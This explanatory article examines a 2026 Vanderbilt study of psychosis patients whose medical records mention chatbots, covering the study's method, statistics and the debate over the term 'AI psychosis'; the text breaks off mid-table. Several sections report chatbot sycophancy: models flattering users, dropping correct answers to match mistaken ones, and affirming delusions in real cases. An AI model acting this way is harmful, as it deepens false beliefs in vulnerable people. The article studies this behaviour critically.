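# The Vanderbilt study of chatbot use in the medical records of patients with psychosis (October 2026)

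## Psychosis, chatbots and the term "AI psychosis"

On October 7, 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a study by Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. They searched for mentions of artificial intelligence in the records of people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) puts the number of people at 215,712. The search led the researchers to 73 patients with psychosis. In the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they wrote that they judged chatbot use to have worsened the psychosis or set it off in 28 of these patients.

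### What psychosis is

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality. It occurs in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and some dementias, and after taking some drugs. Like a fever, it is not a disease in itself. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, defines it by the presence of at least one of three core symptoms: delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech (Hudon and Stip, 2025, *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*).

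A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. For example, someone has a delusion if they are sure the neighbours have bugged their flat and take each failed search for a microphone as proof that it is well hidden. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that this definition does not clearly separate delusions from superstition, religious conviction or conspiracy theories, so a psychiatrist must also consider the person's culture and other symptoms.

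A hallucination is a perception without an external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room, and is as vivid as ordinary hearing or sight. (In AI, "hallucination" has an unrelated meaning, a false statement in a model's output.) Disorganised thinking shows in speech that drifts from topic to topic or stops making sense.

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 60.7% were in a first episode, meaning they had never had psychosis before. The early phase of schizophrenia and related disorders tends to fall in adolescence and early adulthood, which are also the ages of heaviest generative AI use, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Some first-episode patients would therefore be chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect on mental health.

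Doctors often cannot tell which illness is causing a first episode of psychosis. The same delusion can occur in a brief psychosis that clears within weeks or at the start of schizophrenia, and the DSM allows a diagnosis of schizophrenia only after signs have lasted six months. Steven Kushner, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, says in NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI model may help predict onset of schizophrenia after early psychosis* that psychiatry has no reliable way to judge at that stage who will need long-term care. The first diagnosis in the record is therefore often "unspecified psychosis", which is used when the psychosis does not yet fit a specific disorder or a doctor cannot yet assign it to one.

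### Why a chatbot can agree with a false belief

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that encodes patterns from very large collections of text, as Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues explain in an article for clinicians. Given the conversation so far, the model computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. This procedure does not check whether the user's premise is true. Suppose someone writes that a neighbour has been sending coded signals with a porch light, and asks what last night's signal meant. Natural continuations include an interpretation of the signal and a gentle suggestion that there may not have been one. Which reply appears depends a good deal on how the developer trained the model after it had learned patterns from text.

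That later training tends to make a model agree with its user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, accurate or not. If raters reward agreement, training produces sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user whether or not the user is right.

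Sycophancy also affects answers to factual questions. Au Yeung and colleagues review tests including SycEval, from 2025, which used mathematics and medical questions. Its developers reported that models dropped a correct answer to fit the user's mistaken one in 14.66% of cases. In SYCON-Bench, which tests longer exchanges, models typically gave in to the user within a few turns.

Long conversations can also reinforce a belief, because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once a chatbot has accepted a premise, that acceptance influences its next answer, and the user sees an apparently knowledgeable partner agree. Au Yeung and colleagues call this an "echo chamber of one" and contrast it with a social media feed, where the influence runs mostly in one direction. Hudon and Stip compare it with cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which a therapist keeps the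 patient's trust while patiently testing the belief against evidence. A chatbot that only validates the belief can keep the user's trust, but it leaves out this testing.

Developers can make chatbots less sycophantic, but users do not always like the result. Nielsen and Osler recount that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5, then restored some of the friendliness within weeks because people found the new model cold.

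This explains how a chatbot comes to agree with a delusion. Whether that agreement makes anyone more ill is a separate, empirical question, which people were asking before there were cases to study.

### From a warning to a label

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, tried ChatGPT soon after its release and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He said so in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. As PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* recounts, he argued that chatting with it feels like talking to someone alive, even though the user knows it is a machine. He thought this dissonance might feed psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases to draw on, so he invented some, including a person who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is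 spying through the chatbot and another who believes they have devised a planet-saving climate plan with its help.

In 2025 the press began to report real cases. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* summarises two that ended in death. A 35-year-old man with severe mental illness believed that he had reached a sentient being named Juliet through ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had cut him off from her. A 56-year-old man had long conversations with ChatGPT, which he called Bobby, and came to believe that people around him were conspiring against him. Hudon and Stip cite a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation report on two less extreme cases. A 26-year-old needed hospital care after months of intensive exchanges with a chatbot left him with delusions about living in a simulation. A 47-year-old became convinced that he had found a revolutionary mathematical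 theory, helped by ChatGPT's repeated praise.

By July that year, Østergaard (2025) had written *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". He told his university that he was quite certain of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested the hypothesis. He wanted case reports from clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments.

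He had good reason not to rely on newspapers. A press report may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, as the expert in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warned, and the people in such stories have often been staying up all night and avoiding company, which can contribute to psychosis even without a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues add that journalists hear about the dramatic cases, while nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no harm. The Vanderbilt study partly addresses these problems because its cases come from clinicians' notes on a known population of patients, but it still lacks a known population of chatbot users.

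The phrase "AI psychosis" spread through headlines before researchers had agreed on its meaning. In September 2025, O'Toole noted that the term was recent in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. That same month, Au Yeung and colleagues observed in *The Psychogenic Machine* that researchers and the media were using it interchangeably with "chatbot psychosis" and "ChatGPT psychosis", with no agreed definition. They thought "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" might be more precise but kept "AI psychosis" for simplicity, defining it as the onset or worsening of any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged interaction with AI.

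Hudon and Stip, two psychiatrists based in Montreal, used the term much more cautiously that December in the journal *JMIR Mental Health*. They use it strictly as a descriptive label, not as a new diagnosis or a causal claim. They applied an old model in which psychosis emerges when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with, and treated the chatbot as a new kind of stress that is always available, emotionally absorbing and apt to make people lose sleep. The term had already been in circulation for months, though Oleg Lishchuk (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* on the Russian science site N+1, credits the pair with proposing it. Their contribution was to limit what using the term implies.

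### The dispute over the name

Some of the objections are to the word "psychosis". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, prefers "AI-associated delusions" because the published cases repeatedly show delusions, while hallucinations are rare and classical thought disorder is not prominent. James MacCabe, who wrote *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* with Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, called "psychosis" a misnomer in a *Wired* interview that O'Toole quotes. He suggested "AI delusional disorder", since he saw no evidence that AI affects any feature of psychosis other than delusions.

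Delusions alone can be enough for psychosis under the manual's definition, so this objection can show that the term is imprecise but not that it is wrong. The objection also rests on cases that came largely from the press, and reporters do not examine people for thought disorder. Still, readers who hear "psychosis" will imagine more symptoms than the reports describe.

The "AI" half of the name is a bigger problem. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, dislikes "AI psychosis" because it implies that the AI directly caused the illness. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are an early sign of the mania rather than a cause, and heavy chatbot use might also be an early sign of illness. Alternatively, a chatbot might worsen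 or hasten an episode that would have happened anyway. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves all of these possibilities open.

Nielsen and Osler make the same point with a parody, noting that psychiatrists do not diagnose "job loss psychosis", although losing a job can come before a breakdown. They also argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis from nothing, there should be many more cases, given how many people use them. This argument counts against the idea that chatbots can cause psychosis in anybody, but not against the idea that they can aggravate an illness that is already developing, which Nielsen and Osler consider plausible.

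They also doubt that there is a new condition to name. People with psychosis have long built the technology of their day into their delusions. In a case published in 1810, James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. The theme of a delusion is a poor guide to the illness behind it, since a belief in spying neighbours can occur in both schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI could hide such differences. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, likewise think a new diagnostic entity unlikely, but they grant that chatbots, unlike books and films, converse with people. A chatbot could therefore help someone work out the details of a delusion.

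A loose label can also do harm. *The Psychogenic Machine*'s definition would include a person with an anxiety disorder whose worrying and insomnia got worse, even if they had not lost contact with reality. People who have merely grown attached to a chatbot may hide it for fear of being thought psychotic, and then nobody close to them notices if the attachment turns into something worse. Au Yeung and colleagues raise another possibility, that people will interpret their own experiences through a label they came across online or in conversation with a chatbot.

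The case for keeping the name is mostly practical. Doctors are more likely to ask about something that has a name, and Au Yeung and colleagues draw a comparison with gaming disorder, whose entry into the diagnostic manuals raised awareness of problem gaming. Shared criteria would let researchers count the same thing and let regulators log cases as they log the side effects of medicines. Nielsen and Osler object to the term but concede that an eye-catching name puts pressure on AI companies where there is little regulation. Some researchers use the term as shorthand, including Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), who apply it to both "induced" and "associated" cases in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*.

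Bergson and colleagues also kept the term "AI psychosis". Their preprint's subtitle referred to evidence of "the new clinical phenomenon", a phrase missing from the title Psychiatric News gives for the journal version. MacCabe's objection has less force against their study than against the newspaper cases, because all 73 patients had a primary diagnosis that included psychosis. Sarma's objection has more force against the study, because the Vanderbilt raters applied the label where they judged that chatbot use had worsened or triggered the psychosis. In their results, the term therefore includes a judgement about cause.

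## How the Vanderbilt team searched and sorted the records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed that more of their incoming patients had delusions about AI. Psychiatric News reports that they searched the medical centre's records to find out how common such patients were and what might put a person at risk. The number of cases may be somewhat higher at Vanderbilt than at a hospital picked at random, because a hospital whose staff had seen nothing unusual would have had less reason to look, and some of the patients who prompted the search are probably among those counted.

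### From 578,058 encounters to 73 patients

Electronic health records store diagnoses and prescriptions in coded fields that a computer can count, but most of what patients tell doctors goes into notes written in ordinary sentences. Chatbot use normally appears only in those notes, if at all, so the team had to search the text.

The team began with everyone who had received mental health care at the centre since December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. These 215,712 people had 578,058 encounters over the next 40 months, according to Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*. An encounter is one recorded contact with the medical centre, such as an appointment or an emergency department visit. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику*, calls encounters "episodes", which is confusing because one episode of psychosis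 can involve many encounters.

The team then searched the notes for words connected with AI. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples. "ChatGPT" has only one meaning, but doctors also use "AI" for adrenal insufficiency and aortic insufficiency, and a note can mention artificial intelligence just because the patient works in software. The team could hardly leave "AI" out, so someone had to discard the irrelevant hits. Liu (2026), in *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, describes a keyword search followed by manual screening.

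The keywords give only a rough idea of which chatbots patients used, because the matches also depend on how clinicians worded their notes. The matching word was "ChatGPT" for 15 of the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group (53.6%), which Lishchuk reports as the share who used ChatGPT. But a note saying that someone "talks to AI all night" would match on "AI", even though that patient may well have been using ChatGPT too.

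The team also discarded records if the primary diagnosis (the main condition a doctor listed) did not include psychosis. This rule is much stricter than the broad definition in *The Psychogenic Machine*, but it excludes some people who arguably belong in the study. For example, if a woman believed a chatbot was sending her secret instructions but her doctor listed alcohol dependence as her main condition, the keyword search would find her record and the team would then discard it.

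These steps left 187 encounters of 73 patients, about one encounter in every 3,100. Three raters then read the notes.

The preprint and the journal version seem to give different end dates for the search. The June 2026 preprint gives April 1, 2026, while Psychiatric News, reporting on the journal version, gives April 15. The team may have extended the search while revising the paper, or one of the dates may be a mistake. The difference matters little, because the team found fewer than two eligible patients a month on average, so two more weeks would add about one, and both versions have the same 73 patients in groups of the same size.

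### The three groups

The team grouped patients by whether their notes showed that they used a chatbot and, if so, whether that use had set off the psychosis or made it worse.

The raters answered yes to both questions for the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group. Another 17 went into the neutral use group because they used a chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 went into the AI-related psychotic content group because AI featured in their delusions but their notes showed no chatbot use. Lishchuk explains that the team included these last two groups only for comparison.

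Three invented notes, none of them from the study, show how the sorting works. Here is the first:

> *This note is invented.* The patient is a 22-year-old student with no psychiatric history. His flatmate brought him in after three weeks of poor sleep. He believes his lecturers hide messages to him in their slides. He pastes the slides into ChatGPT every night and says it "found the pattern". His flatmate reports that he has been far more certain since.

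This student belongs in the AI psychosis group. The note documents chatbot use and connects it with a delusion that has become firmer.

> *This note is invented.* A 45-year-old woman has had schizophrenia for twenty years. Her voices are quieter on the new dose. She plans the week's meals with ChatGPT and is pleased with the results.

She has psychosis and uses a chatbot, but nothing in the note connects the two, so this is neutral use.

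> *This note is invented.* The patient is a 38-year-old man who is convinced that an AI in the building's wiring reads his thoughts and passes them to the landlord. He has taped over the sockets.

This man's delusion centres on AI, so he goes into the group with AI-related psychotic content, even though he may never have used a chatbot.

If a nurse had asked the man how he spends his evenings and recorded that he questions a chatbot about the wiring, the raters would have had to consider AI psychosis. Their scheme allowed for such a case, since one of the four roles they could assign to a chatbot in that group was "object", meaning that the chatbot is the focus of the delusion. Two men with much the same delusion could therefore end up in different groups because a clinician asked only one of them about his evenings. The definitions also do not clearly settle where to put someone who plans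 meals with ChatGPT and separately believes that an AI has tapped her phone.

The four roles (catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object) come from a typology by the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors, which Harvard Gazette described in April 2026. The Vanderbilt team adopted the roles before the rating began, which kept the raters from inventing categories to suit the cases, though some cases might not fit any of the four.

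Lastly, according to Lishchuk, the team checked whether clinicians had noted chatbot use when the patient first came in with psychotic symptoms. This separates the invented student from, say, a man who has had psychosis since 2015 and started using ChatGPT in 2024. Such a note shows that the patient was using a chatbot during the first episode, but not whether the chatbot use or the psychosis began first. Someone who comes in after three bad weeks may have been both unwell and using a chatbot the whole time.

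### What never gets into the notes

The method depends on clinicians having recorded chatbot use. Psychiatrists routinely ask new patients about alcohol and drugs, so a record will often note when a patient does not use them. But a record that does not mention chatbots may mean that the patient does not use one, that nobody asked, or that the patient mentioned it and the doctor did not think it worth recording.

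Clinicians have only recently begun asking patients about chatbot use. In University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, a psychiatrist named Taylor says he has started asking his patients about it. A ScienceAlert article still treats it as an open question whether therapists should ask about generative AI as they do about substance use. If more clinicians began asking as press coverage grew, later notes would mention chatbots more often even if patients' behaviour had not changed.

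Patients do not always volunteer the information either. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. Her parents reported her chatbot use after they confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. If they had not found the messages, her doctors might have recorded delusions of grandeur and voices and had no reason to write the word "chatbot".

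Chatbot use can also be recorded too late for the check on first episodes to find it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who came to a first-episode programme believing that online media contained coded messages for him. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had improved little. His parents described growing secrecy, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. A keyword search of all his records might well find the later notes, but a search limited to his first visit could easily find nothing, even though he was plainly in a first episode.

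The study probably missed some patients because of gaps like these. But the raters could also have wrongly put people in the AI psychosis group, so the true number could be lower than 28.

### Judging whether a chatbot made someone worse

The raters read clinicians' notes, not conversations with chatbots. They learned what a chatbot had written only through the patient's memory and the clinician's summary, often from a single interview. Information can be lost at either step. A man in the middle of a psychotic episode may report that ChatGPT confirmed his mission when it had in fact suggested that he see a doctor. The note may also contain only "has been using AI a lot" when, for three months, a chatbot had agreed with everything the patient wrote.

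A case report can quote the conversation itself. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes excerpts in which the chatbot appeared to support the patient's delusions and contradict medical advice. With a full log, a researcher can look up when a belief first appeared and what the chatbot replied. This is why some psychiatrists want to study logs directly, as López González describes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

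Even a complete log would not show whether the chatbot made the patient worse, because heavy use can also be an early sign of illness, as the showers were for Sarma's patient. ChatGPT may have turned the invented student's passing suspicion into a conviction, or he may have been using it at three in the morning because he was already ill and could not sleep. His flatmate's remark that he grew more certain is consistent with either explanation.

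When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they ask whether the symptom began after the first dose and whether it eased once the patient stopped taking the drug. These questions are harder to answer for chatbots. The date of first use is often missing from the notes, and a patient who goes into hospital may lose access to the chatbot and start antipsychotic medication in the same week. If the delusions then fade, either change could be the reason.

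One limitation of the study, according to Psychiatric News, is that nobody has clinically validated its rating system. Researchers validate a scale by checking that different raters reach the same answer from the same material, and that the answers agree with some independent measure. Here they might compare ratings based on notes with ratings based on chat logs. Having three raters reduces errors from careless reading but does less to correct an assumption they all share. For example, if all three expect a sycophantic chatbot to make delusions worse, they could agree on a wrong rating.

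Most patients' notes probably showed whether they had been ill before, which could also have biased the study's main result. Raters might have been more likely to attribute psychosis to a chatbot when someone with no history of it fell ill after weeks of heavy use than when someone had had schizophrenia for twenty years. Even if they didn't notice they were doing this, it would put more first-episode patients in the AI psychosis group whether or not chatbots affected them more. One person could remove the psychiatric history from the notes before another rated them, although such details are hard to remove completely.

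According to Lee, Sheffield said the study cannot show whether AI use causes psychosis or worsens it. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint, where the team concluded that AI most often "exacerbated an existing condition". Her caution suits the method better. For the 28 patients, three readers were persuaded by the notes that AI had done this, which is useful evidence but much weaker than a measured effect.

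All the records come from one medical centre, whose clinicians have their own ways of asking questions and taking notes. The records leave out people who seek care elsewhere or never seek it. A Danish team that also searched clinical notes covered a whole region's psychiatric services, with nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

### What the design adds to single cases

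Despite these weaknesses, the study can do things that a single case cannot. Dolan (2025), in *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, describes a report by doctors who thought a chatbot had played a significant part in a young woman's false beliefs. Such a report can follow one person's illness closely and alert other doctors to similar cases. But like the cases in newspaper stories, published case reports may not be typical, because doctors also tend to publish the cases that strike them as unusual.

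The Vanderbilt team applied the same search to everyone in a defined population, so striking and ordinary cases were equally likely to turn up, provided that someone had written a search term in the record. The team could therefore report the cases as a share of a known number of patients. The search also found 17 people with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed unremarkable, including a woman who used a chatbot to plan her meals, which nobody would have written up as a case report.

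The comparison groups can be used to test two simple explanations for the high share of first-episode patients in the AI psychosis group. The share is much lower in the neutral use group, whose members also use chatbots. This is evidence against the explanation that first-episode patients tend to be young and young people use chatbots more. The group with AI-related psychotic content doesn't have a similarly high share either, which is evidence against the explanation that people new to psychosis are more likely to build AI into their delusions.

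The quality of the notes limits these comparisons. Lee points out that first-episode patients may have longer intake interviews, which would give clinicians more chances to record chatbot use. Since a single question can move a patient from AI-related psychotic content to AI psychosis, longer interviews could account for part of the difference between those two groups. They less easily explain the difference from neutral use, because a long interview should also reveal neutral uses such as asking for recipes.

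This difference might reflect what clinicians choose to write down. A doctor who meets a newly ill student wants to know what has changed in recent months, and so has good reason to record chatbot use that seems relevant. Using a chatbot for meal planning is more likely to come up with a long-term patient, when there is time to talk about the week. These habits could put more first-episode patients in the AI psychosis group and more long-term patients in the neutral use group, even if chatbots affected both kinds of patient in the same way. The groups are so small that a few patients could produce the difference. Adding or removing one person changes the neutral use group's percentages by up to about six points.

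## Who the 28 patients were

Lishchuk reports that the 73 patients were between 17 and 81 years old, with a median age of 32, and that 65.8% of them were men. The 28 in the AI psychosis group were significantly younger than the others (p = 0.02). Lee gives their median age as 27.5. Nineteen of the 28 were men (67.9%), which leaves 29 men among the other 45 patients (64.4%), a similar proportion.

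The groups differed most in how many patients were having psychosis for the first time:

| Group | Patients | In a first episode | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 42% to 76% |
| Neutral use | 17 | 3 | 17.6% | 6% to 41% |
| AI-related psychotic content | 28 | 8 | 28.6% | 15% to 47% |

The p-value is 0.006 for the difference between AI psychosis and neutral use, and 0.03 for the difference between AI psychosis and AI-related psychotic content. Patients with AI psychosis were also diagnosed with unspecified psychosis more often (p = 0.03). The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric hospital stays, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts.

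### How much 28 patients can settle

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Suppose each of the 45 patients in the AI psychosis and neutral use groups had a card, with "first episode" written on 20 of them. If someone shuffled the cards and dealt them into piles of 28 and 17, a split at least as lopsided as the real one would turn up in about six deals out of 1,000, so p = 0.006. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, calculates this probability directly and reproduces both p-values for first episodes.

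So chance alone is an unlikely explanation, at least for the difference from neutral use, but the size of that difference is very uncertain. The gap of 43 percentage points between AI psychosis and neutral use has a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 63 points. If the 28 patients were a random draw from a large number of similar patients, the interval for the share in a first episode would run from about 42% to 76%, so first-episode patients could be a minority of such patients. These intervals account only for chance, not for gaps in the notes or mistakes by the raters.

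Reclassifying a single patient could make the difference from the group with AI-related psychotic content statistically insignificant. If a clinician had not asked one of the 17 first-episode patients about chatbots, and the raters had therefore put that patient in that group, the p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The difference from neutral use is only slightly sturdier, because moving two first-episode patients from AI psychosis to neutral use would raise its p-value to 0.07.

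The team made seven comparisons: two of first episodes and one each of age, unspecified psychosis, hospital stays, prescriptions and suicide attempts. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The strictest common correction divides that cut-off by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.007. Only the difference in first episodes between these patients and those with neutral use has a p-value below that, at 0.006. The correction is too strict when characteristics overlap, as first episodes and youth do, but it is still a reason to trust that result more than the others.

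The non-significant results are even weaker evidence because the groups were so small. With 28 patients in each of two groups, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 35 percentage points, such as 50% against 15%, but is more likely to miss smaller ones. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other had attempted suicide, a study of this size would miss the difference at least two times in three. So the results give little reason to think that patients with AI psychosis had the same psychiatric histories as the others.

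A group with so many people new to psychosis should have fewer past hospital stays and prescriptions than a group made up mostly of long-term patients. Perhaps it did, but the groups were too small for the difference to be clear. Or many of the first-episode patients may already have been treated for something else, since people can have depression or bipolar disorder for years before their first psychotic episode.

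### "Hungry for answers"

Sheffield, who specialises in treating psychotic and delusional disorders, thinks people in early psychosis turn to chatbots to try to understand what is happening to them. She told Psychiatric News that the beginning of psychosis is confusing and odd, and that people going through it are "hungry for answers".

A man who has begun to feel that strangers on the bus are exchanging looks about him may not yet know what the looks mean. If he asks a friend, the friend may frown or go quiet, and Lee points out that an awkward silence can make a person doubt a strange idea. A chatbot has no face to read, and it may help him turn a vague feeling into an explanation. Someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years is less likely to be looking for an explanation, because he may have settled on one long ago or accepted that the looks are a symptom.

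Sheffield had described part of this before the study. In the Shrinks Rap podcast interview *Can AI Bots Cause Delusions?* (2025), she explained that a chatbot can mirror and amplify distorted beliefs by bypassing reality testing, the ordinary process of checking an idea against the world. That could happen to anyone with a distorted belief, including a long-term patient whose delusions have returned, so it does not predict that first-episode patients would stand out. The hunger for answers does predict this, which makes it a useful addition, but she offered it to explain a result she already had. The team sorted patients by the chatbot's apparent effect, which does not show what the patients had hoped to learn from it.

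The 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas partly fits her account, because he already believed in the coded messages before his chatbot use peaked. But his treatment was also going badly at the time, and a young man withdrawing from his family might spend his evenings with a chatbot even if he isn't looking for an explanation.

The records can't show whether Sheffield is right. If early psychosis leads people to use chatbots, the notes would describe newly ill patients who used one heavily and got worse, even if the chatbot's answers did no harm.

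Sheffield's claim also covers people at "clinical high risk", who have mild or brief symptoms that may or may not develop into psychosis. The Vanderbilt team kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, so the evidence for this part of her claim has to come from elsewhere.

### Age, fuller histories and unsettled diagnoses

The low first-episode share in the neutral use group counts against the idea that first-episode patients stand out only because young people use chatbots more. But young people may also use chatbots differently, perhaps talking to them for longer, later at night or about more personal things. If that kind of use causes the harm, the AI psychosis group would be young for reasons unrelated to first episodes.

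A made-up example shows how much age could matter. Suppose that 60% of patients under 30 are in a first episode, compared with 10% of older patients, and that being in a first episode does not make anyone more susceptible to a chatbot. If three-quarters of the AI psychosis group are under 30, 47.5% of that group will be in a first episode. If a quarter of the neutral use group are under 30, 22.5% of that group will be in a first episode. Age alone would then produce a gap of 25 percentage points, more than half the gap the team found.

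The natural check is to compare patients of the same age. With larger groups, researchers could test whether a 25-year-old in a first episode is more likely to have AI psychosis than a 25-year-old who has been ill since 18. But the neutral use group has only three first-episode patients, so researchers would learn almost nothing by dividing them among several age bands.

The longer interviews that new patients may get do not easily explain the difference from neutral use, but what patients leave out might. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of how patients use language models, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they have shared with it. A woman who has been ill for years might tell her doctor that she plans meals with ChatGPT but not that she spends nights asking it about her neighbours. The raters would have put her in the neutral use group.

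Families could make such omissions less common among first-episode patients. The parents of the 13-year-old girl in London, for example, reported her chatbot use. A young person in a first episode often still lives at home and may well come to the appointment with a worried relative, while a 50-year-old with a long-standing illness is more likely to come alone. If relatives reveal what patients leave out, first-episode patients would be counted under AI psychosis rather than neutral use more often than long-term patients with the same habits.

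Another competing explanation is that technology enters delusions particularly often in first episodes, as ScienceAlert reports. The group with AI-related psychotic content is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Its first-episode share, 28.6%, is low compared with 60.7% but might still be high for Vanderbilt. For example, if 10% of all Vanderbilt patients with psychosis were in a first episode, 28.6% would be nearly three times the usual share.

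Unspecified psychosis is a diagnosis one would expect in a group with many first episodes. In Columbia University's *Faculty Leverage Machine Learning for Early Detection of Mental Illness*, Kushner says that about 8% of people with psychosis in a dataset from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, eventually develop schizophrenia. A doctor who diagnosed schizophrenia at the first visit would usually be wrong, so many doctors leave the diagnosis open.

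If half of all first-episode patients and a tenth of everyone else had an unspecified diagnosis, about 34% of the AI psychosis group would have one, compared with about 20% of the other 45 patients. This difference would appear even if the diagnosis had no separate connection with chatbots. To show such a connection, the team would have to find that unspecified diagnoses were more common in the AI psychosis group when comparing only first-episode patients. There could be one, because a doctor who suspects that a chatbot set off the psychosis has no diagnosis for that and might choose "unspecified" instead.

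Youth, first episodes and unspecified diagnoses therefore look less like three discoveries than like three signs that these patients had become ill recently.

### From a share of cases to a risk

The 60.7% is the share of the 28 patients who were in a first episode of psychosis. It doesn't show that a person in a first episode is at high risk from chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, cites the 61% as support for saying that first-episode patients may be especially vulnerable. Psychiatric News writes that AI-induced psychosis was "most common in" people in a first episode, which sounds like a rate among those people.

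Seventeen of the 28 patients were first-episode cases, but this does not by itself show that first-episode patients were more likely to be among the 28. Most car crashes, similarly, involve right-handed drivers because most drivers are right-handed. Comparing the two groups requires dividing the 17 cases by the number of first-episode patients at Vanderbilt, and the other 11 by the number of patients there who had had psychosis before.

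Call these two numbers F and L. The rate of AI psychosis among first-episode patients, relative to the rate among the others, is then

(17 / F) ÷ (11 / L) = 1.55 × (L / F).

The same 28 cases could occur whether or not first-episode patients had a higher rate. If the centre had treated 2,000 first-episode patients and 8,000 others, the rates would be 0.85% and 0.14%, so first-episode patients would have about six times the rate of the others. If it had treated 6,000 and 4,000, both rates would be about 0.28%.

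First-episode patients had the higher rate if they made up less than 60.7% of all the patients with psychosis. That seems likely, since schizophrenia can last for decades and a large medical centre sees many people who have had it for years. In the two comparison groups combined, 11 of 45 patients (24%) were in a first episode. If that share held for all the centre's patients with psychosis, the rate among first-episode patients would be nearly five times as high as among the others, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 13 times. But those 45 patients are in the study because their notes mention AI, so they may not be typical.

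Even the true value of F would be only the chance that raters, reading a first-episode patient's notes, judge the case to be AI psychosis. It would not measure the danger of using a chatbot. If first-episode patients were twice as likely as other patients to use one, they would have twice as many cases per patient even if every user's risk were the same. Someone in a first episode who wants to know whether to stop using ChatGPT needs the rate among first-episode patients who use chatbots.

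Researchers could find that number by asking every new patient about chatbot use instead of relying on what happens to be in the notes. They would also have to follow patients who do not use chatbots, because many people in a first episode get worse for a while without ever using one. A doctor who sees only chatbot users cannot tell how many of them would have got worse anyway.

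## What part the chatbot was judged to have played

For the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the raters also decided what role the chatbot had played. One imaginary patient can illustrate all four roles. She arrives at the hospital convinced that her employer is having her followed.

If a patient has suspected for a month that her employer is watching her, and a chatbot then agrees that a grey car outside her flat is suspicious, the chatbot is an amplifier, because it reinforces a distorted idea she already had. If she believes that the chatbot is conscious and that her employer has ordered it to watch her, it is the object, because the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

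In another version, she was well when she started using the chatbot to draft a complaint about overtime, and she began to think that someone was following her only after they had exchanged messages every night for three weeks. Here the chatbot was a catalyst, because it brought on new symptoms in someone previously well. A chatbot is a co-author when it helps to build up a harmful story over many exchanges. The woman supplies a number plate, the chatbot suggests who might own the car, she adds a motive, and after several hundred messages they have invented a conspiracy with named members.

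The raters mostly chose amplifier:

| Role | Patients | Share of the 28 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
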